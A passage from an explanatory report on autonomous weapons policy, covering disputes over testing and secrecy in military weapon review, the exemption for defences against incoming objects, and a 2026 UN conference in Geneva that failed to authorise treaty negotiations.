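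None of these sources compares the harm from weapons with and without tested controls. The history of fuzes supports the officials' view, but the Patriot shootdowns are a reason not to be overconfident. CNAS acknowledges that technical measures may not correspond directly to operational performance.

Secrecy makes the officials' case harder to check. The spokesperson wouldn't discuss the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 statement that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the directive's senior review. If the army publishes neither its pass criteria nor its results, outsiders can't tell whether a weapon passed a demanding test or an official simply approved it.

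The two sides are closest on weapons that defend troops against other machines. The directive exempts certain defences against incoming objects from senior review, and Human Rights Watch says this exemption "may be legitimate". Both sides might therefore accept a patrol robot that could fire only at drones, within a set area and with a reliable lock. If the robot could also choose people as targets, better test results wouldn't settle the disagreement.

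Governments haven't settled the question either. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the experts' final text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. But on 21 November a UN conference in Geneva failed to authorise negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference works by consensus, and opponents included the United States, which favoured voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law already covered such weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

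The conference gave its expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Until then, each army will largely set its own limits on how its robots may fail.
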